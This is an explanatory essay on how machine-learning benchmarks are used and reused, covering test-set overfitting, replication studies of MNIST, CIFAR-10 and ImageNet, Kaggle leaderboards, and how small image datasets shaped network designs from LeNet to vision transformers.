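Models can be hard to compare when a field has no standard benchmarks, as research on satellite images shows. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models for such images. The papers used 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. The review concludes that nobody can tell from the published results which model is best.

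The Gini coefficient for these benchmarks was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found. The coefficient measures how unequally datasets are used, but not whether two papers share a dataset, and readers need a shared dataset to compare them. Papers are also hard to compare in neuromorphic computing, which models hardware and sensors on the nervous system. Researchers have 423 datasets to choose from, but according to *LAND* (2026), the median paper cites only one.

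A wide choice of benchmarks also makes it easier to report only the favourable ones. Suppose a new method is as good as its rival, so that each has an even chance of winning on any benchmark. If researchers must report three particular benchmarks, the new method has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. If they can test on ten and report the best three, the chance of reporting three wins is about 95%. A fixed set that everyone expects to see removes most of this freedom to choose.

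Results on the same dataset aren't always comparable. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which two or more papers reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, supposedly using the same procedure. The typical difference was 0.1 points, but in 47 cases it was at least five. On a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, a general-purpose model called CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Authors may have copied scores from papers that divided the data differently, or put less effort into tuning a rival's model than their own. MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with a fixed test set and a simple score, which prevents some of these discrepancies.

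The main objection to relying on a few datasets is that scores can improve without the methods getting better in general. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes how one team may try many settings until one happens to suit the test images, and how a research community may slowly adapt its methods to a dataset as each group builds on earlier tricks. This reliance also affects which kinds of method flourish.

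When a field uses only a few datasets, their flaws can also spread through its research. In face recognition, Koch and colleagues found that most work relied on eight datasets, many of them with substantial racial and gender biases, even though police forces use the technology. Four of the eight had received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. By 2021 the creators of two had withdrawn them, one after serious ethical objections. Datasets of handwritten digits or clothes, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, carry far less of this risk.

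Koch and colleagues consider some concentration on a few datasets healthy, because researchers can judge a benchmark's quality only after many of them have used it. The corrections to MNIST and ImageNet support this, since few researchers would spend months checking the labels of a dataset that nobody used. Corley and colleagues recommend that each paper on models for satellite images report results on a small shared set of benchmarks and add tests for any other claims.

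## What repeated testing on the same images does to the scores

MNIST's test images and labels have been on a public web page since 1998, so anyone can score a model on them as often as they like. Suppose a researcher trains a network with a hundred different settings, scores each version on the 10,000 test images and keeps the best. Part of the winner's lead is luck with those particular images and will not carry over to new ones. If other researchers start from the winner and do the same, more luck can build up. Scoring many models on the same test set and basing later choices on earlier scores is called test-set reuse. The worry is that after thousands of rounds the scores keep improving while the models get no better at reading new digits.

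Researchers knew the danger of reusing test data long before MNIST existed. *Datasets* quotes a warning about "training on the testing data" from a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had worked on Highleyman's cards. Duda and Hart added that researchers often miss the problem until they obtain new samples. Few people follow the usual advice to leave the test set until the end of a project, and popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, is stricter and says that a test set is no longer a true test set once a researcher has designed a second model after seeing the first one's test score.

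*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a trick that raises a test score without any learning. Suppose a test set has 4,000 images in two classes, with hidden labels, and someone submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. By chance, about half of the lists will score slightly above 50%. They keep only these lists and take a majority vote on each image. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels a little more often than it disagrees, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list would score about 61%, but it would be right only half the time on any other images. Blum and Hardt simulated the trick with 4,000 labels that counted towards a leaderboard and 8,000 that did not. The final list's leaderboard score was far too high, and it did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

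### The margin of error of one score

Even a test set that nobody has used before gives an imprecise score. Chance typically shifts a 1% error rate on 10,000 images by about 0.1 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 points, or between 80 and 120 mistakes. Halving that margin takes four times as many images, or about 40,000. MNIST's makers had prepared 60,000 test digits, and the full set would have given a margin of about ±0.08 points.

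The interval is valid for one use of the test set. If researchers score 50 models and give each a 95% interval, two or three will probably miss the true error rate. The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of models. With 50 models, each interval may miss only 0.1% of the time, and the margin for a 1% error rate widens from ±0.2 points to ±0.33. With a thousand models it is ±0.40, and with a million it is ±0.54. The margin grows slowly because large chance deviations are very rare.

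The correction for repeated testing assumes that someone fixed the list of models before running any tests. If researchers had worked that way, repeated testing would have done little damage to MNIST's scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare the two cases in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For *k* models chosen in advance and tested on *n* images, the largest error in any score is of the order of √(log *k*/*n*). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(*k*/*n*), as it does in Blum and Hardt's trick. Leaving out constant factors, 1,000 models and 10,000 images give about 0.03 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. In theory, then, scores could be wrong by tens of percentage points, and researchers had to find the actual error by experiment.

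### Counting only the images on which two models disagree

Most researchers want to know which of two models is better, and this takes far fewer test images than measuring either error rate precisely. Yadav and Bottou recommend a paired test, which runs both models on the same images and counts only those that exactly one model misclassifies, because the other images don't show which model is better. Let *n*₁₂ be the number of images that only model 1 misclassifies, and *n*₂₁ the number that only model 2 misclassifies. If the models are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to fall in either count. Model 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if *n*₁₂ − *n*₂₁ is at least 1.7 × √(*n*₁₂ + *n*₂₁).

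In their example, model 1 misreads 200 of the 10,000 images. Model 2 gets 40 of those right but misreads 10 others, so it makes 170 mistakes. The difference is 30 and the square root of the 50 disagreements is about 7.1, so model 1 is behind by 4.2 standard deviations. Two equally good models would produce a lead that large about once in 91,000 times. A researcher who accepts a total risk of 5% could therefore make up to 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set and still count this difference as significant. Comparing the two error rates separately stops distinguishing the models much sooner. After 50 experiments, the corrected interval for model 1 is 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes model 2's 1.7%.

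Yadav and Bottou also point out that four extra mistakes in 10,000 images can be enough to call a model worse. At the 5% level, the minimum is five, and only if all the disagreements between the two models go the same way. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all go against a given model one time in 16, which is more than 5%, while five would do so one time in 32.

The statistical test explains why a heavily reused test set might still rank models correctly even when their measured error rates are too low. But it still assumes that the comparisons were fixed in advance, so Yadav and Bottou needed new images to check whether the ranking holds.

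### Scores on the lost MNIST digits

Yadav and Bottou trained a range of models on MNIST's training set and tested each one on both the 10,000 published test digits and the 50,000 they had rebuilt from NIST's files. The rebuilt digits were well suited to measuring the effect of repeated testing because they came from the same source as the published ones and nobody had tuned a model on them.

| Model | Error on the published 10,000 | Error on the 50,000 new digits |
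|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (majority of the closest 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did worse on the new digits, but the ranking hardly changed. The committee from an online MNIST contest remained the best. ResNet-18 and VGG-11, two convolutional networks newer than LeNet-5, swapped places, but their scores on the published digits had differed by only four images. The best number of neighbours and the best settings for the support vector machine were the same on both sets of digits. The best perceptron had 700 hidden units on the published digits and 1,100 on the new ones, but paired tests found no significant difference between sizes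 in that range.

Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people feared. Their results may overstate it, because the published digits could be a little easier. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 were designed for photographs, not to fit MNIST's test images, yet their error rates rose by about as much, in proportion, as that of LeNet-5, which Bell Laboratories developed on these digits. The seven rises are also not independent evidence, because all the models were tested on the same two groups of images, and if one group is easier, all the models will do better on it.

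### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no lost test images to recover, so a group at Berkeley and MIT made new ones by repeating the original procedures. They started with CIFAR-10, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018). Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so they could look up the search term it came from. They listed the 25 most common terms for each class, which together covered more than 95% of the dataset. The most common term for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.

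One of the researchers then took the role of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. This person followed the original instruction sheet, used existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each search term as a guide, and picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures. A colleague, in the role of Krizhevsky's team, removed doubtful ones. The researchers sampled about 2,000 pictures in the same proportions of search terms as the original and deleted near-duplicates, including near-duplicates of pictures already in CIFAR-10. They ran no models on the new pictures until the set was finished.

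For ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, had Mechanical Turk workers check them in the original way, and kept ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. They tested models from about a decade of research on both new sets. These are some of the results:

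| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| PyramidNet with automatic augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
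| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, where the drop equals roughly five years of progress. The order of the models barely changed. On both datasets, a straight line fits the relationship between old and new accuracy well, with a slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. A model that scored four points higher than another on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore tended to score nearly seven points higher on the new one.

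### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop: chance in drawing the new test images, adaptation of the models to the old ones, and a real difference between the two kinds of image. Chance is far too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images the probability that it would move a score by more than two points is less than 1 in 10,000.

Later models did not lose more points than earlier ones on either dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the most recent and most accurate models lost the fewest. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost more, because researchers had had longer to tune them to the old test images. Their scores would have kept rising on the old test while levelling off on new images.

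Whether better models cope better with new images depends on how the loss is measured. The slope of 1.7 suggests that they do, but the best model's error rate grew by a larger factor (from 1.6% to 4.5%, or 2.8 times) than that of the random-features model (from 14.4% to 26.9%, or 1.9 times). Recht and colleagues got a closer fit with a probit scale, which converts a proportion to the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, the best model, ResNet-110 and the random-features model lost almost the same amount, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45. This is what one would expect if every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the new images are harder by a fixed amount. It gives no sign that heavily tuned models fared worse, though Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could have lowered all the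 models' scores by about the same amount, which this test would not detect.

Recht and colleagues therefore blamed the images, and used ImageNet to show how much the choice of images can affect scores. A picture's selection frequency is the proportion of workers who marked it as belonging to its class. The main new test set matched the selection frequencies of the original pictures, and two others favoured pictures that more workers had marked. Recht and colleagues had checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set and by 3.2 points on a set with frequencies of at least 0.7, but rose by 2.1 points on a set of the most frequently marked pictures. This range of 14 points is about as wide as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks they tested, apart from AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it.

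This was puzzling because the matched set should have been as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, their record matches that of the trick coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

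About ten workers judged each picture, so a measured selection frequency of 0.75 could belong to a picture whose true frequency was 0.65 or 0.85. Most pictures in the unfiltered Flickr pool were poor, so when a Flickr picture measured 0.75, that figure was more often too high than too low. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality check, so those that measured 0.75 tended to have a true frequency at least that high. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) of the new ImageNet test set has the intended quality and the rest is as poor as the Flickr pool, where *n* is the number of workers per picture and *α* and *β* describe how quality varies in the pool. If *α* and *β* are both 2, as in their illustration, 71% of the pictures have the intended quality with ten workers and 91% with forty.

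Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Better screening of workers probably raised both figures, but the original pictures now had a clearly higher average. In Recht and colleagues' own raw data, using five workers per picture instead of ten widened the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14, as expected if the explanation is right. After reweighting the new pictures to match the original ones in true selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01.

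After the correction, the slope is about 1, so a gain on the original ImageNet test images comes with a gain of about the same size on the new ones. Adaptation could account for some of the remaining 3.6-point drop. So could a subtler bias, because workers approved the original pictures in two rounds, years apart, and the new ones in only one. The correction also makes the models look less fragile than Recht and colleagues had thought, since much of the drop came from pictures that workers also found less clear.

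Engstrom and colleagues did not re-examine CIFAR-10, where two people chose the new pictures without using selection frequencies. Removing duplicates accounts for part of the drop in CIFAR-10 scores, but Barz and Denzler's clean-up of the original test set lowered models' scores by only 0.41 points on average. Retuning the models' settings recovered about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues also tested people on the pictures, and the ones hardest for models were not significantly harder for people. Most of the CIFAR-10 drop is therefore still unexplained.

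### The record of 120 contests

A cleaner test needs two sets of images drawn at random from the same source, with one kept secret while people tune on the other. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, has produced many such pairs by dividing each contest's test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public scores while the contest runs, and the private scores decide the winner.

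In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In one of these, a homework contest at Berkeley, students made 1,480 submissions on MNIST digits, with 3,000 public and 7,000 private test images. For each contest, they looked at all the submissions and then at the top 10% by public score, which should have adapted most to the public test data. They found little or no sign of overfitting across all submissions. The evidence was less clear for the top 10%, but any loss in accuracy was typically below one percentage point.

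Roelofs and colleagues found a plausible fault in most of the contests that were exceptions. One, about decoding brain recordings, had test data from only seven people, and its organisers had split the data by person, so the public and private parts had different distributions. Another had only 500 test items, 400 public and 100 private. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and Yadav and Bottou concluded the same from MNIST.

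Kaggle's contests are a milder case of repeated testing than MNIST or CIFAR-10. They last for months rather than decades, Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and contestants know that a secret score will decide the result, so they have a reason not to chase small gains on the public one. But the contests cover many kinds of data and model, which the studies of new image test sets do not.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

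In theory, repeated testing could do much more damage than anyone has found, and several features of ordinary research help to explain the difference. One is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Models agreed on 85% of the images on average, compared with the roughly 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

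Researchers can safely reuse a test set more often when the models they test give similar answers. If one model's test score is close to its true accuracy, the score of another that gives nearly the same answers is probably close too, so testing it adds little risk of a misleading result. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models with 75.6% accuracy researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. They got 257,397 without considering similarity, and about four times as many when they allowed for 85% agreement between models. The number rose to about 100 million when they also assumed that models make independent mistakes outside a group of easy images.

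These figures apply to models chosen in advance. When researchers choose models based on earlier scores, the calculation must include every model they might have tested, which could easily be 100 million. However, models chosen this way are still similar. Twenty designs picked at random from a run of DARTS, an automatic search for network designs, had an average accuracy of 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and agreed with each other on 97.5% of the images. Mania and colleagues don't know why models are so similar, or whether they are also similar outside image classification.

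### The number of classes

Blum and Hardt's trick works well with two classes because a random guess is right half the time. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right one time in 1,000, so the best of many random lists has only a few more correct labels than the others, and combining the best lists by vote raises the score very little. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of tests needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

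They also tried deliberately to inflate a score on ImageNet. Starting from random labels worked poorly, so they started from the predictions of a standard model with about 75% accuracy. The most effective method used only the model's top two guesses for each image, which almost reduced the task to two classes. After 5,000 tests, it raised the score by about three points without making the model any better. A researcher acting in good faith is unlikely to do this by accident.

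MNIST has only ten classes, and they may protect it less against overfitting to the test set than that number suggests. Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the images that are hard to classify and the labels that are plausible for them. A hard digit usually has just two plausible labels, such as 4 and 9. But few digits are hard for good networks to classify, so tuning can change an MNIST score by only a fraction of a point, though that can still be a large part of the remaining error.

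### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own remedy for overfitted leaderboards is an algorithm that they call the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size, such as half a percentage point, and keeps a record of the best error rate published so far. For each new submission, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If this is lower than the recorded best by more than the step, it rounds the new rate to the nearest step, publishes it and records it as the best.
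3. Otherwise, it publishes the old best again.

With a half-point step, submissions with error rates of 5.0%, 4.8%, 4.3% and 4.6% would produce published scores of 5.0%, 5.0%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The contestant never learns that 4.8% was slightly better than 5.0%, so they can't build on a small gain that may be luck. The published rate can improve at most 200 times between 100% and zero, and from any other submission the contestant learns only that it was not clearly better. Blum and Hardt prove that, whatever strategy the contestants use, the error in the published best score grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of that number.

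A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets the step itself. It compares the new submission with the best one image by image, as in the paired test, and requires a lead of more than one standard error. In their simulation of the random-guess trick, this version kept the published score close to the true score. When they reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

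Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow a rule like this unintentionally if they use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best. *Datasets* calls a similar idea the leaderboard principle. Researchers try to beat the best published result and publish only if they do so clearly, so small differences between models rarely guide what others do next.

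The explanation is weaker for MNIST than for a contest with secret labels, because researchers can compute exact scores in private, and papers do report tiny gains. If two models disagree on ten test images, the self-adjusting Ladder would require a lead of more than three images, and many neighbouring entries on the archived MNIST leaderboard are probably closer than that. An and colleagues set their MNIST record with a method close to Blum and Hardt's trick, using networks chosen by test score in place of random lists. The chosen group made only about half as many mistakes as groups of their networks drawn at random, so choosing by test score can halve the apparent error at the very top of the leaderboard.

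*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends that organizers of a series of contests keep several test sets. After each round, the test set just used becomes a validation set, which researchers may use freely to choose between models, and an unused one replaces it. The rebuilt digits gave MNIST an unused test set in 2019, but they are also public, and they become less useful as a test set each time someone chooses a model by its score on them.

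## How benchmark images shaped network designs

Repeated testing on the same benchmarks has mostly not changed how models rank, so researchers can use benchmark scores to decide which network designs to keep. LeCun was already choosing designs this way at Bell Laboratories, using tiny digit images, before MNIST existed.

### Fewer weights for small images

In 1989, Yann LeCun compared five network designs on 120 digits drawn with a computer mouse, twelve of each digit. He placed each drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions, which gave 480 images, and randomly chose 320 for training and 160 for testing.

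| Network | Connections | Free weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers with local connections | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| The same, with shared weights in the first | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Shared weights in both hidden layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks labelled every training image correctly, so they could be compared only by their accuracy on the test images. The most accurate network had the most connections but the fewest separate weights to learn, because many of its connections shared weights. LeCun concluded that a network classifies new images more accurately if its designer uses knowledge of the task to limit the number of separate weights it has to learn.

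However, the test favoured his preferred design. With a random split, about 97% of the test images had a copy in the training set that differed only by a small sideways shift. Networks with shared weights respond similarly to a stroke and its shifted copy, so the gaps would probably have been smaller on new drawings.

LeNet-5, which LeCun's group published in 1998, uses the same ideas. Each unit in its first layer receives input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and units at different positions share their weights. The next layer combines each block of 2 by 2 outputs into one, which lowers the resolution and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less.

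The savings are large even in the first layer. LeNet-5 adds a blank border to each MNIST image to make it 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. A 5-by-5 filter fits in 28 positions in each direction, so it produces 784 outputs, and the layer's six filters produce 4,704. The number of weights depends on how the outputs connect to the pixels:

- If every output had its own weight for every pixel, plus one constant, the layer would need 4,704 × 1,025 = 4,821,600 weights.
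- If every output had its own weights for just its patch of 25 pixels, plus the constant, the layer would need 4,704 × 26 = 122,304.
- In LeNet-5 all the outputs of a filter use the same 26 numbers, so the layer needs 6 × 26 = 156.

A fully connected version of LeNet-5 would have had about 4.8 million weights in its first layer alone, or 80 for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights in total. Only 1,716 of them belong to the layers that use filters to find shapes in the image and reduce its resolution. The rest are in the last layers, which combine those shapes into an answer.

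The size of the dataset also influenced the size of the network. LeCun's group had pruned its ZIP-code network to about 2,600 weights. This version, now known as LeNet-1, had an error rate of 1.7% on MNIST but was too small to make full use of the new training set. The group therefore built LeNet-4, with about 17,000 weights and an error rate of 1.1%, and then LeNet-5.

From June 1996 the company NCR put a LeNet-based reader into banks' cheque-processing machines. By 2001 these machines were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

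### A near tie on MNIST

Bell Laboratories was also where Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes developed the modern support vector machine, so MNIST's makers had worked on both of the rival methods. These are some of the results from the February 1999 leaderboard, which *Datasets* reproduces:

| Method | Error on plain training digits | Error with distorted copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | not listed |
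| Multilayer perceptron, hidden layers of 500 and 150 units | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| Nearest neighbours with a distance that tolerates small distortions | 1.1% | not listed |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 0.8% (a variant) |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 0.7% (a boosted group of networks) |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8% |

LeNet-5's lead of 15 images over the support vector machine could be chance, and with distorted copies added the two were level.

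The support vector machine did surprisingly well, given that it used no information about which pixels are neighbours. It compared two images by multiplying the grey levels of matching pixels, adding up the products and raising the result to the fourth power. Scrambling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way would change neither these sums nor the classifier's answers, but it would leave LeNet-5's filters of little use. The knowledge of images built into LeNet-5 therefore prevented about 15 errors per 10,000 digits.

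That knowledge is less useful on MNIST than elsewhere because the digits are already scaled and centred. Two 7s therefore overlap on many pixels, and comparing pixels directly works well.

A support vector machine then took the lead on MNIST in 2002 with an error rate of 0.56%, and a convolutional network trained with elastic distortions passed it a year later with 0.4%. Neither lead was large enough to persuade researchers who favored the other method.

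Since accuracy could not decide between neural networks and support vector machines, other considerations counted for more. Koch and Peterson (2024) describe why neural networks fell out of favour around 2000 in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on interviews and publication counts. Support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees, whereas training a neural network might not find the best weights and took long runs, repeated attempts and skill that was hard to write down.

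### What changed in 2012

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs labeled 100,000 test photographs, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

ImageNet's photographs show objects of many sizes, anywhere in the frame, against varied backgrounds. Two pictures of the same breed of dog may have almost no matching pixels, so comparing them pixel by pixel is little help in identifying what they show. ImageNet teams that did not use neural networks first converted each picture into hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained a classifier on those. A convolutional network learns its own measurements, and ImageNet's 1.2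 million training pictures were enough for it to learn good ones.

The amount of data also caused problems for kernel methods such as support vector machines, which had done well on MNIST. In their standard form, they compare training images in pairs. ImageNet has about 20 times as many training images as MNIST, which makes about 400 times as many pairs. For a given number of passes through the data, the time to train a neural network grows only in proportion to the number of images, and much of the work is simple arithmetic that graphics processors can do in parallel. Koch and Peterson write that other families of methods could not exploit these processors or the larger datasets to the same extent.

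AlexNet's design was not very new. Koch and Peterson call it nearly identical to LeCun's 1989 network, but with eight layers instead of three and 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. In a lecture, Ludwig Schmidt, who made the new ImageNet test set with Recht and colleagues, listed AlexNet's other changes, each of which added between zero and two percentage points of accuracy. They included a simpler function for the units' outputs and dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Krizhevsky tuned the network on ImageNet for a year.

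Six teams entered the 2012 competition and 24 entered the next one. Nearly all entrants soon followed AlexNet in using convolutional networks, which grew from AlexNet's eight layers to 19 in 2014 and about 150 in 2015.

### Small pictures in the development loop

AlexNet grew out of work on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky had written fast neural-network code for the dataset's 32-by-32-pixel images, got good results and then scaled the approach up. Hardt writes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that researchers commonly tried new designs on CIFAR-10 and enlarged the promising ones for ImageNet. According to folklore in the field, some of the best ImageNet designs began that way.

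Training a network on CIFAR-10 takes far less computation than training it on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 1,024 pixels each, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million, which researchers usually crop or shrink to 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. One pass through ImageNet therefore covers about 24 times as many images with 49 times as many pixels each, so it requires roughly 1,200 times as much computation for a convolutional network with the same filters.

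Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google automated the routine in 2017 to produce NASNet. Their search did not design a whole network. It looked for two small building blocks, one that keeps the resolution of its input and one that halves it, and worked as follows:

1. A separate neural network, the controller, proposed a pair of blocks by choosing from a list of 13 operations and deciding how to connect them.
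2. A program stacked copies of the blocks into a small network, trained it briefly on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on images held back from the training set.
3. The controller learned from this accuracy, so that blocks like the successful ones became more likely in later proposals.
4. After the search, the researchers stacked more copies of the best blocks, with more filters in each, and trained the resulting network on ImageNet from scratch.

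The search used 500 graphics processors for four days. The same search on ImageNet would have required 1,200 times as much computation, which would have taken those processors about 13 years.

The blocks in NASNet were chosen by a search on CIFAR-10, but they also worked well on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger images. The best version of NASNet had an error rate of 2.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, NASNet classified 82.7% of the validation images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best hand-designed network of the time, with 28% less computation. A small version for mobile devices reached 74.0%, about three points above hand-designed networks of similar size.

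Part of this success came from choices Zoph and colleagues made before the search began. The operations on their list were all convolutions, ways of reducing detail or ways of passing the input on unchanged, so the search could only return a convolutional network. They fixed the plan for stacking the blocks by hand. The search then used CIFAR-10 scores to pick the best combination within a family of designs already known to be good. NASNet also lost its lead on the ImageNet pictures whose labels Northcutt and colleagues corrected, so that lead may have come partly from learning the labellers' habits.

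### Vision transformers and the amount of data

The transformer, a type of neural network, did badly on small datasets but came to lead image classification. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translating text. Each layer updates its representation of every word using a weighted mixture of all the other words, and it calculates the weights from the words.

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to pictures with few changes. Their vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and treats the patches like the words of a sentence. Apart from the patches, the design has almost none of the knowledge about images that is built into a convolutional network, so it even has to learn from examples which patches are next to each other.

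Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two sizes of the network on three collections and then measured their accuracy on ImageNet, after some further training on ImageNet's own pictures:

| First trained on | Base model (86 million weights) | Large model (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| The wider ImageNet collection, 14 million images | 84.0% | 85.2% |
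| JFT, Google's private collection, 303 million images | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The larger vision transformer was less accurate than the smaller one when trained only on ImageNet, but three points more accurate when trained on JFT first. Convolutional networks of comparable size beat both by a few points when trained on ImageNet alone. When trained on a random 9 million images from JFT, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as long to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. The largest vision transformer used about a quarter of the computing of a leading convolutional network also trained on JFT, and reached 88.6% on ImageNet compared with 87.5%.

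LeCun's five networks had shown that built-in knowledge about images helps when there are few examples. It matters less with more examples, because a network can learn the same things, or something better, from the data. In 2020, comparing the two designs only on CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet competition data would have favored the convolutional network, which was the better choice for datasets of that size.

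The training method accounted for some of the gap. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a network the size of the base model on ImageNet alone and reached 81.8% by altering the training pictures much more heavily. Data augmentation made up for some of the missing images, as distorted digits had for MNIST. The top two models in Volkov and colleagues' 2026 tests on relabelled ImageNet pictures are both vision transformers.

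### Muon, from CIFAR-10 to language models

Some researchers use CIFAR-10 to compare training methods by how quickly they train a network to 94% accuracy on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, took this target from a Stanford contest that ran from 2017 to 2020, and notes that 94% matches one measurement of human accuracy.

A time limit favours different designs from an accuracy score. Jordan's network has fewer than two million weights. Its biggest single gain came from calculating the first layer from the training images and then keeping it fixed, which cut the number of passes through the data from 45 to 21. The network also predicts from six slightly different versions of each test image, which is allowed because the measured time includes the predictions. Without the extra versions, it would reach 93.2%.

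Short training runs make it possible to detect very small improvements. Because results vary from run to run, a researcher needs about 133 runs to confirm a gain of 0.02 percentage points. Jordan calculates that these runs take 11 hours with a standard network and about seven minutes with his.

Later in 2024 Jordan and others used a new optimizer, Muon, to lower the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6. An optimizer adjusts a network's weights during training. The weights of one layer form a table of numbers, or matrix, and at each step the optimizer calculates a matrix of changes. This matrix combines independent directions of change, each with its own strength, and in practice a few strong directions dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so that weak directions, which may matter for rare cases, also affect the weights.

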